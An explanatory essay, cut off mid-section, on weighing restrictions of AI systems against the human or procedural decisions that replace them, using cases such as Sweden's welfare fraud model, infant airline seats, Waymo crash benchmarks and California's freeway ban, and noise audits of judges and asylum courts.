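# Judging AI restrictions against the human discretion they restore

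## AI restrictions and the human decisions that follow them

Public agencies, courts, banks and hospitals use AI systems to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, which defendants to release before trial, and which scans a doctor should read first. Lawmakers, regulators and the agencies themselves sometimes restrict these systems. A *restriction* is any rule or design choice that stops or limits what an AI system may do, or sets conditions on it, from a ban to a compulsory human signature. The cases still need deciding, and the *replacement process* is whatever takes over: a person, a person with another tool, a different AI system, or nobody. Judged by its consequences, a restriction is worth having if it prevents more harm than the replacement process adds.

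In 2013, Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine-learning model that gave applicants risk scores, and a high enough score triggered a fraud investigation. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and found that it over-selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education, and that innocent members of these groups were more likely to come under suspicion. In June 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection into checks on parents who claim a benefit for looking after a sick child. According to IMY's closing decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), Försäkringskassan had already switched the model off by the time it replied in September, and IMY closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been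 lawful.

In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, a spokesperson named absence data that employers now send in, rather than caseworkers' unaided judgment, as the model's successor. The agency expected this data to give "relatively good accuracy". Outsiders have little to check that forecast against, because the agency had refused to tell Lighthouse Reports even how many people the model flagged. The money lost to incorrect payments also matters in judging the suspension. In Socialdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728 av Isabell Mixter (V) Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), the minister for social insurance told parliament that Sweden's welfare systems pay out an estimated 15 to 20 billion kronor wrongly each year.

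In a simplified example with invented numbers, a regulator tells a benefits office to stop using its screening model, and caseworkers go back to reading applications and picking out the doubtful ones. Of 10,000 claims, 500 are wrong.

| | Model | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent for investigation | 1,000 | 600 |
| Wrong claims caught | 300 | 150 |
| Correct claims investigated | 700 | 450 |
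| Wrong claims missed | 200 | 350 |
| All errors | 900 (9%) | 800 (8%) |

The regulator can judge the model's 9 per cent error rate only by comparing it with the caseworkers' 8 per cent. It also needs to consider the kinds of error, which the overall rates don't show. The ban spares 250 blameless households an investigation but lets 150 more wrong claims through. The model also does better on the share of investigations that find a wrong claim, at 30 per cent against 25. Finally, the 8 per cent has to reflect the people who will do the work after the ban. A figure from before the model arrived may describe staff who had half the caseload and have since retired.

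### Kinds of restriction

Who decides next depends a good deal on the form of the restriction.

| Restriction | In a benefits office | Who or what decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law forbids the office to score applicants for fraud | Caseworkers, a fixed rule, a simpler statistical tool, or nobody if the checks lapse |
| Suspension | The office switches the model off while lawyers examine it | Any of the same, under a stopgap that staff may expect to end |
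| Limit on scope | The model may rank claims but may not stop a payment | The model within the limit, a caseworker beyond it |
| Forbidden input | The model may not use nationality | The same model, working from the inputs that remain |
| Required human sign-off | No investigation opens until an officer approves it | An officer who may already have seen the model's score |
| Refusal built into a model | A general-purpose chatbot declines to judge whether a claim looks fraudulent | The user alone, the user with another model, or whoever the user asks instead |

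One law can contain several kinds of restriction. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain systems used for social scoring, and requires public authorities to assess the risks to human rights and put safeguards in place before they use other systems to determine access to benefits. Agencies also drop tools voluntarily, as Amsterdam did with the welfare-fraud model described in Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*.

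Even withdrawing an AI tool completely does not always leave decisions to unguided human judgment. Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022) reports that when Oregon's human services department retired the algorithm that helped its staff choose which families to investigate, it moved to a procedure called Structured Decision Making. Judging Oregon's choice therefore requires comparing the algorithm with that procedure rather than with a social worker's unguided judgment.

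Forbidding an input is the least visible of these changes because the software still produces the same kind of score. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that deleting a protected attribute such as gender does not keep that information from the model, because other inputs carry much of it. The restriction therefore changes which evidence the model relies on and may or may not change who gets flagged.

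### Discretion, bias, noise and disparity

*Discretion* is a person's authority to decide a case by judgment when no rule determines the answer. A caseworker told to check every claim above 10,000 kronor has no discretion, while one told to check claims that seem doubtful has a great deal.

Discretion can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Statistical bias* is the average error of a set of decisions in one direction. If caseworkers overestimate overpayments by 200 kronor on average, their estimates are biased, even though some are too low. *Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that should be decided alike, as when two caseworkers read the same file and one opens an investigation while the other pays the claim. If every caseworker in an office overestimates by exactly 200 kronor, the office has bias but no noise. Sunstein (2022) stresses in *Governing by Algorithm?*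 that both produce errors and that public institutions can suffer from either or both.

Newspapers usually use "bias" to mean a *group disparity*, a difference in decisions or errors between groups of people. An internal assessment by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in February 2024, which Computer Weekly also describes, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom its model referred for possible fraud. A disparity is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Ferrara describes two common measures. *Statistical parity* requires that the system flag the same share of each group. *Equalized odds* requires that it flag the same share of wrong claims in each group, and the same share of correct claims. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, with 100 wrong ones in the first group and 50 in the second. A perfect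 screener would flag 10 per cent of the first group's claims and 5 per cent of the second's, which satisfies equalized odds but not statistical parity.

The last term, *counterfactual baseline*, means what would happen in the same cases under the alternative policy. In the invented office, investigations of correct claims fell from 700 to 450 after the model was removed. But if the office had already planned to raise the model's threshold, and that change would have reduced the number to 500, the ban accounts for only 50 of the 250 fewer investigations.

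### Risk tradeoffs

Regulators met this problem long before AI. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener named it *risk tradeoff analysis* in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. The risk a policy is meant to reduce is the *target risk*, and a risk the policy creates is a *countervailing risk*. For example, when regulators banned cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, for fear that they caused cancer, consumers switched to saccharin, which also came to be suspected of causing cancer.

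Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people, in a scheme that Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, reproduce. It fits the benefits office well:

- **Risk offset** (same type, same people): the applicants whom the model wrongly flagged now face wrongful investigation by caseworkers.
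- **Risk substitution** (different type, same people): those applicants escape investigation but wait weeks longer for their money, because checks by hand are slow.
- **Risk transfer** (same type, different people): caseworkers wrongly investigate other applicants instead.
- **Risk transformation** (different type, different people): taxpayers cover more wrong payments.

Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, compares the harm that risk management can cause to the injuries that medical treatment causes. By the official count he cites, passenger-side airbags had by then saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. He also argues that the risk to workers who clean up a toxic site counts against the clean-up only to the extent that it exceeds the risk they would have faced in another job.

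These arguments are compatible with supporting regulation. Wiener thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, and he asks regulators to seek the largest net reduction in risk, which "do no harm" would not deliver. Rascoff and Revesz are less comfortable with the method. They object that in practice analysts look for harmful side effects and ignore helpful ones, which biases their results against regulating. For instance, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust cut air pollution as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Retiring a secret screening model could have side benefits too, such as allowing an office to explain to an applicant why it picked her claim.

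### Infant seats on aircraft

The best-documented dispute of this kind is over whether to require restraints for infants on planes. US rules let a child under two fly on an adult's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not make them, has long wanted every infant in a proper restraint. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Restraint use on aircraft* (2001) recommends the same. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules, agrees that a seat is safer but declines to require one.

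FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimates the effects of requiring infants to have their own seats on planes. An average party of 2.2 people plus an infant would have to buy an extra ticket and pay 45 per cent more. The FAA assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Over ten years, that would add 11.3 million family car trips, or 6.4 billion vehicle miles. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, about 72 more people would die. The FAA compared this with the three infants whom seats would have saved in the previous 32 years, and at most one more in the next ten to fifteen.

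The weakest part of the estimate is the share of families who would switch to driving, which the FAA had not measured. It guessed that a third of those still flying trips under 500 miles would switch, and reasoned that this was if anything low, because 95 per cent of travellers already drive such distances. But families who still fly that far presumably have some reason to.

In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated what share of families would have to drive instead of fly for the rule to cause more deaths than it prevented. They estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, and that the rule would do net harm once 5.4 per cent of families switched. That threshold rose to about 13 per cent if each switch added only 200 miles of driving instead of 300, and fell to about 1 per cent if these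 parents drove as dangerously as the average motorist.

The FAA's figures imply a far lower threshold. It attributed 72 deaths to 14 per cent of families switching to driving, or roughly five deaths per percentage point, so a switch of 0.2 per cent would cancel the one life saved. Both analyses count against the rule, but they differ more than twentyfold on how much switching would cancel its benefit. This is partly because the FAA estimated that the seats would save one life a decade, while Newman and colleagues estimated four. The FAA also assumed longer drives and a higher death rate per mile.

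The NTSB never accepted the FAA's argument. In *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004), it maintained that the FAA's projections rested on incomplete information. It later looked for a clear relationship between diversion from air travel and road accidents and found none, according to Network for Public Health Law's *The Debate over Air Safety and Children* (2019). This is weak evidence against the FAA's prediction of about seven extra deaths a year. Interstate crashes involving passenger vehicles killed 3,548 people in 2009 alone, and an effect of one part in five hundred would disappear in ordinary yearly variation. The prediction is also unconfirmed, because the United States never adopted the rule and nobody has seen how many families would drive.

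Both sides might accept a different policy. Miller, summarising the 2003 study for doctors, repeats the suggestion that airlines let parents reserve an empty neighbouring seat for free on flights that are not full. More infants would travel in restraints, and families would have no new reason to drive.

The FAA has not always applied its own test. Kaufman (2026), in *Allow Carriers on Planes*, admires its refusal to ban lap infants but objects to its ban on wearing a baby in a carrier during take-off and landing. The tests behind that ban compared restraint devices with one another but not with a parent's arms, which hold the baby once the carrier comes off. A regulator who measures only an AI system's errors before restricting it likewise fails to compare the system with the human decisions that would replace it.

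### Two starting points

People who agree on the error rates of humans and AI systems can still disagree about how much those rates should count in deciding whether to restrict AI. Some, including Sunstein, start from the flaws of human judgment and would hold an AI system to the standard of the officials it replaces. Others believe a human should make certain decisions about a person, whatever the error rates.

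## Choosing which human decision-maker to compare with

An error rate for "humans" always belongs to particular people doing particular work, so a regulator has to decide which people and which work before comparing any numbers. Suppose a city is considering a ban on driverless taxis at night. It can fix the comparison in four steps:

1. Name the cases the restriction covers. Here they are taxi trips in the city between, say, 10 pm and 5 am. The cars' daytime record matters only as far as it predicts how they drive in the dark.
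2. Name the replacement process. Some passengers will hire a human driver, some will drive themselves, perhaps after drinking, and some will take a night bus or stay at home.
3. Fix the period. A ban that starts next spring will stop next spring's software, which may drive differently from last year's.
4. Choose the outcome and the unit for counting it. A taxi that covers two miles for every mile with a passenger on board must have half the crash rate per mile of a private car to be equally safe per trip.

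US federal agencies follow a similar rule when they estimate the costs and benefits of a regulation. Under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, they measure effects against a baseline, the "best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". The wording dates from 2003, and a January 2025 executive order restored it in place of a 2023 revision. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice greatly affects the results, analysts should consider trying more than one.

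Without a ban, an AI system keeps running and its developer keeps updating it. People take over only if the system is banned, so analysts have to forecast their performance as well as the system's.

### Four benchmark humans

The *benchmark human* is the person whose performance the AI is compared with. The main candidates are the people who will actually decide, the average decision-maker, a careful and competent one, and the best one available. If driverless taxis had 3.0 crashes per million miles, for example, whether they counted as safer than human drivers could depend on which of these benchmarks was used.

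| Benchmark human | Crashes per million miles | Driverless taxis by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Actual replacement, if passengers drive home from bars | 6.0 | Half as many crashes |
| Actual replacement, if experienced taxi drivers take over | 2.8 | Slightly more crashes |
| Average driver | 4.0 | A quarter fewer |
| Careful and competent driver | 2.5 | A fifth more |
| Best available driver | 1.5 | Twice as many |

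Only a comparison with the driver who would actually take over can show whether the ban will reduce crashes, and that driver can be better or worse than average. The average driver is a reasonable substitute when nobody knows who will take over. The careful and competent driver is the standard the law sets for anyone at the wheel, whether or not most people meet it. The best available driver is a fair comparison only if the regulator can supply one, just as a hospital's top radiologist is a fair comparison only if the hospital has few enough scans for that person to read them all.

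### Britain's two tests

Britain has written two of these comparisons into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish safety principles and give them particular regard when deciding whether a self-driving vehicle can travel safely without a driver. The Department for Transport's consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), gives the principles' two required aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The department's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

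A vehicle can pass one test and fail the other. The hypothetical taxis crash more often than careful drivers, but they would make the roads safer if they replaced average drivers. A car could also drive as well as a careful person and still increase the number of crashes, by drawing passengers off trains or driving many miles empty. The road-safety test better shows whether a restriction prevents harm, because it depends on what would happen otherwise.

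The careful-driver test came out of a long argument. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart considered three standards in the review that led to the Act:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

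In June 2026 the department proposed that automated vehicles need only match careful and competent drivers. It reasoned that this already demands more than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It found no measurable definition of a higher standard. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard. The department expected that a higher standard would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits.

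The argument about delay depends on numbers that the department did not give. Suppose vehicles that met the proposed standard would prevent 100 serious injuries a year, while a stricter standard would take two years longer to meet and then prevent 120 a year. The delay would result in 200 injuries that the proposed standard would have prevented, and the stricter standard would need ten years of operation to make up for them. If it prevented 200 a year, it would need two.

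In the Department for Transport's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), some respondents object that comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers, especially average ones, could entrench an unambitious standard. They say people expect these vehicles to be much safer than that, as they do trains and planes. Others suggest checking the quality of design and testing before authorisation, and comparing the vehicles with human drivers later, once enough self-driving vehicles are on the road.

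The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise. Instead, examiners would look for careful behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for the situations the examiners test, but the tests provide little evidence about rare situations, where software may fail in ways that a person would not. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the transport secretary to report each year on how the vehicles perform.

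"Careful and competent" can also describe quite different people. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a definition based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, which is close to the best-available benchmark.

The trade body ITS UK backed the draft in September as a "strong and sensible foundation" (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). News coverage up to early December does not mention a final version, so the proposed standard could still change.

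### Making crash rates comparable

The best-studied comparison with human drivers comes from the United States, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

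Those rates are corrected for differences in reporting. Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal government, including many too minor for a driver to report to the police, while state records of human crashes include only those reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of the automated vehicles' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They found that only 22 per cent met that test, even with the doubtful cases included. If the same share held for Waymo's driverless cars alone, counting every report would have given them about 5.8 crashes per million miles and made them look worse than human drivers.

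Human crashes are still somewhat under-reported, because real drivers don't report every crash a reasonable person would. If they reported four in five such crashes, the true human rate would be about 5.1 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would grow from 68 to 75 per cent. Insurance claims don't depend on police records. The Department for Transport cites a study, using data from Waymo, that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

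The comparison also depends on the city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) breaks down the institute's results by location. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. A careful driver who crashed 40 per cent less often than the average would therefore crash less often than Waymo's cars in San Francisco but far more often than them in Phoenix. The human figures cover drivers in general and don't show how much safer careful drivers are.

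Rear-end crashes give a rough idea of how Waymo would compare with the Law Commissions' driver who never causes an accident. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The commissions' driver would presumably never run into the vehicle ahead, but other people would still run into the back of him.

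To adjust for place, an analyst calculates the human crash rate in each area and weights it by the miles the driverless fleet covers there. If people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 3 in the suburbs, and the fleet does 80 per cent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.4 crashes per million miles. The same adjustment applies to road type. According to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the IIHS study, Waymo did not operate on freeways in the period studied, and crash rates are far lower on freeways than on city streets. A human average that includes freeway miles is therefore too strict a benchmark for cars that stay on city streets, while an average from city streets alone is too lenient for cars on the freeway.

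According to the same summary, Waymo drove nearly half its miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers injuries per mile even if the driving is no safer.

These adjustments would be difficult to make in Britain. The Department for Transport notes that police figures miss some collisions and that problems at certain forces make local comparisons unreliable. Its draft principles nevertheless call for human data from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Ordinary collision statistics don't separate those drivers from others.

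### California's freeway order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

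The DMV had already tried a milder response. Similar incidents in May led to restrictions and repairs, and Waymo paused its freeway rides. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* attributes some of them to software that prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the roadworks. Freeway rides began to return in late July. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson says the department issued the November order because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, which it considered an imminent hazard. The order will stay in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

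Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's count of 841 fewer injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles against 3.8.

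Waymo's human benchmark of 3.8 is surprisingly high. It covers only crashes that injure someone, yet it nearly equals the 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues found for all police-reported crashes. The two analyses cover different periods and may treat road types and unreported crashes differently. A percentage reduction means little without the human rate it is measured against.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another objection with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles may have been driven by versions of the car that no longer exist. The current version could be safer or more dangerous than the average. The totals also stop in June, before the cars returned to the freeways and before the November incidents.

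Even if the software never changed, a fleet-wide average could hide a serious problem on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025, and stopped for part of 2026. Suppose 260 million of the miles were on streets, with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and 10 million were on freeways, with 2.8. The average would still be about 0.7, and Waymo could still report 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. But if human drivers had 1.0 per million on those freeways, Waymo's injury crash rate there would be almost three times theirs. Its true freeway rate may well be much lower than 2.8, but we can't work it out from the average.

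A freeway average would be better evidence, though it could in turn hide what happens at roadworks, which make up a small part of most journeys. Suppose the order moves passengers into human-driven cars on the same freeways. It then prevents injury crashes only if

*a* + *wp* > *h*

where *a* is Waymo's rate of injury crashes on freeways apart from these incursions, *w* is how often its cars enter closed work zones, *p* is the chance that an entry injures someone, and *h* is the human rate of injury crashes on those freeways, roadworks included. All except *p* are per million miles. If *a* is 0.3, *w* is 2 and *h* is 1.0, the order prevents injury crashes only if more than 35 per cent of entries injure someone. A regulator would also want these figures by severity, since a car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill him.

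The three harmless entries near Burlingame are weak evidence about *p*. Even if half of such entries injured someone, three in a row would be harmless one time in eight. The cars were also probably running much the same software at the same closure, so the three entries are weaker evidence than three separate incidents would be. More useful evidence would be a record of every freeway work zone the cars have passed since the latest repair, showing how often they entered one and how close they came to workers, along with how often human drivers do the same.

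The order's effect also depends on how passengers travel instead. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so some people will take a slower route in the same driverless car, on roads with more crashes per mile. Others will hire a human driver or take their own car. The DMV had good reason to think that the earlier repair had failed, and Waymo's average doesn't rule that out. But the published figures don't establish that the order reduces injuries.

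### A human in the same situation

Most occupations have no equivalent of crash statistics. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, propose that regulators require an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. They reason that professionals already judge one another this way, as when doctors assess whether a colleague's treatment was reasonable. Where performance is measurable, as in reading medical scans, they suggest regulators could set a minimum score, probably at the human level at first, and raise it as the systems improve.

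Experienced caseworkers in the benefits office could apply this standard by reading a sample of the claims the model flagged and deciding whether a sensible colleague would have investigated them. But "the same situation" could mean a caseworker with an hour for each claim or one with eighty more waiting. Reviewers with time to think may picture the first caseworker, while a ban on the model could leave the claims to the second. The model could therefore fall short of the proposed standard and still do better than the office would without it.

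Reed and colleagues allow for such an exception, suggesting that society might accept a diagnostic AI slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and the AI greatly shortens the wait. Suppose a specialist would detect 92 of 100 cancers but can see patients only after four months, by which time 5 of the 92 have become untreatable. An AI system that detects 90 immediately, while all are treatable, gives three more patients a chance of treatment, even though the specialist is better at reading scans.

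## Measuring inconsistency in human and AI decisions

A detection rate of 92 cancers in 100 is usually an average over several specialists, who won't all miss the same cancers. Whether a patient gets treatment then depends partly on which specialist reads the scan. A *noise audit* measures this variation between specialists, which an average error rate doesn't show.

### Noise audits

To run an audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case files to several of the professionals who normally do the work. Each decides without seeing the others' answers. The organisation then measures how far apart the answers are, which it can do without knowing the right answer. *Noise* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time you step on it. You know the scale is unreliable even if you don't know what you weigh.

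*Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes an accidental audit in which a customer of a financial services firm sent the same application to two of its offices, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. The team then ran deliberate audits at two financial firms. For each pair of employees, they divided the gap between the two answers by their average, so quotes of $200 and $400 differ by 67 per cent. According to Collins, the average difference was 48 per cent at one firm and 60 per cent at the other, and experienced staff were no more consistent than their less experienced colleagues. Kling, in *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?*, reports a median difference of 55 per cent among underwriters in one audit. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in such judgments, the median answer was 10 per cent.

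Judges also disagree about how to sentence the same case. In 1977, William Austin and Thomas Williams asked 47 judges to recommend sentences for the same hypothetical offenders. Kling notes that the recommendations for one burglary ranged from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years in prison. In a 1981 survey described on a University of Chicago podcast, about 200 judges considered 16 hypothetical cases and all agreed on prison in only three.

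These figures are striking, but a range depends on the two most extreme people, and a unanimity test fails if one judge in 200 dissents. The average gap between pairs of judges better measures the inconsistency a typical defendant faces. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) also points out that the hypothetical cases chosen for a test may be unusually hard or easy, and that people may answer correctly on a test but behave differently at work.

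### Three kinds of noise

Suppose two judges each sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster, with these invented results in months:

| | Burglary | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Judge B | 38 | 34 | 36 |

Judge B's sentences are six months longer on average. Differences in average severity are called *level noise*. The judges also disagree about which crime is worse. Differences in how people rank or weigh particular cases are called *pattern noise*.

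Statisticians measure each kind of noise by squaring distances from an average, so that the kinds can be added together. Each burglary sentence is 9 months from the average of 29, and each fraud sentence is 3 months from the average of 37. The squares are 81 and 9, which average 45, the total noise squared. Each judge's own average is 3 months from the overall average of 33, so level noise contributes 9 of the 45 and pattern noise the other 36. Ordering Judge B to take six months off every sentence would therefore remove only a fifth of the total.

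*Occasion noise* is variation in one person's decisions on the same case from day to day. To detect it, an auditor has to show someone the same file twice, far enough apart that they don't remember it. The table can't distinguish it from lasting disagreement, since Judge A might give the burglar 30 months next week. Collins cites a study in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63. In another, programmers' two estimates for the same project differed by a median of 71 per cent.

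*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found lasting disagreement among 21 magistrates in 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. Two magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them alike 76 per cent of the time, and different magistrates about 55 per cent.

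The 55 per cent figure probably overstates the usual disagreement. The magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases. Two people who each refused at random at that rate would agree 71 per cent of the time, so the matched cases were probably not typical.

### How noise adds to error

Noise and bias combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between each decision and the right answer. Bias is the average distance, counting decisions that are too low as negative. Noise is the standard deviation of the decisions around their own average.

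Suppose everyone agrees that the right sentence for an offence is 24 months. Three judges give 18, 24 and 36 months, and a model always outputs 30.

| | Average sentence | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 26 | 2 | 56 | 60 |
| Model | 30 | 6 | 0 | 36 |

The judges' sentences lie 8, 2 and 10 months from their average of 26. The squares of those distances, 64, 4 and 100, average 56. Adding the square of the judges' bias, 4, gives a mean squared error of 60. The model has three times the judges' bias and is never right, but its mean squared error is lower.

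That result depends on squaring the errors, which gives one 12-month error the same weight as four 6-month errors. If every month counts equally, the judges and the model tie, with an average error of 6 months. If only excess punishment matters, the judges do better, adding an average of 4 months per offender compared with the model's 6.

The judges could also improve without a model. If three judges drawn from a large bench with the same bias and noise decided each case independently and the court averaged their sentences, noise squared would fall to about 19 and mean squared error to about 23. This would take three times as much of the judges' time, and any bias they shared would remain. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much averaging can help. Experts rated transcripts of simulated counselling sessions, and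 on four of five scales a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26, where 1 means the scores reflect only differences between transcripts. The estimates for averaged ratings were 0.79 to 0.84. These don't directly measure the reliability of the study's own averages, because only eight to ten of the experts rated each transcript, and not always the same ones.

A noise audit measures only the noise term. Without an agreed right answer, a regulator can't calculate the bias of the judges or the model, but can still calculate how biased a perfectly consistent model would have to be before it did worse than the judges. Here that threshold is about 7.7 months, the square root of 60.

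### Evidence from asylum courts

Real cases can reveal noise without an audit if a clerk assigns them to judges at random. Each judge then receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, so differences in their decisions that are too large for chance must come from the judges. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), applied this reasoning to US immigration courts. Among the Miami judges who each heard at least 50 Colombian applicants, the share granted asylum ranged from 5 to 88 per cent. Chance can't explain a range that wide, because a judge inclined to grant half of all claims would grant between about 36 and 64 per cent in 19 out of 20 batches of 50. If the strictest and most generous Miami judges had decided the same claims, they would have disagreed on at least 83 per cent of them.

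Auerbach and Sobel object that such gaps are weak evidence about typical judges. They also note that similar grant rates don't prove agreement, because two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or none. Random assignment doesn't make every comparison fair either. Some judges hear more cases involving children, and judges who served in different years couldn't have received the same cases.

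The two statisticians therefore compared each judge only with colleagues who were in court on the day of an applicant's first hearing, using claims filed between 2007 and 2014. Each claim had one judge, so they could only estimate that two judges would agree on between 63 and 88 per cent of claims. They preferred an estimate of 78 per cent, assuming that evidence missing from the data matters as much as the recorded facts and moves different judges in the same direction.

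They conclude that earlier criticism of the courts went too far. But 78 per cent agreement means more than one applicant in five would get a different result from another available judge. About 60 per cent of the claims also ended without a grant or a denial, for instance because the applicant withdrew, and the analysis counts all of these as "not granted". Agreement on such cases does little to show whether two judges would read the same evidence alike.

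High agreement can also come from denying nearly everyone. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), from the nonpartisan data project TRAC, reports that judges denied 94 per cent of asylum claims in June 2026. Two judges who each denied 94 per cent of claims at random would agree 89 per cent of the time, however many deserving applicants they turned away.

Human consistency also changes over time. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year, only 43 per cent had served before President Trump took office. Three-quarters of the 130 who had decided cases throughout the previous six years were denying a larger share than in 2021. An audit of the judges serving in 2021 would therefore be a poor guide to those deciding cases now. Workload may also matter. *TRAC's Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* notes that other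 administrative courts became less consistent under pressure to clear a backlog, though it found no definite link in the immigration courts. Caseworkers who take over a banned model's cases could face the same pressure.

### The hungry judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the most famous evidence of occasion noise, but also some of the weakest. It examined more than 1,000 rulings by Israeli parole judges. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate jumped back up after a food break. Many readers concluded that judges deny parole more often when they are hungry or tired.

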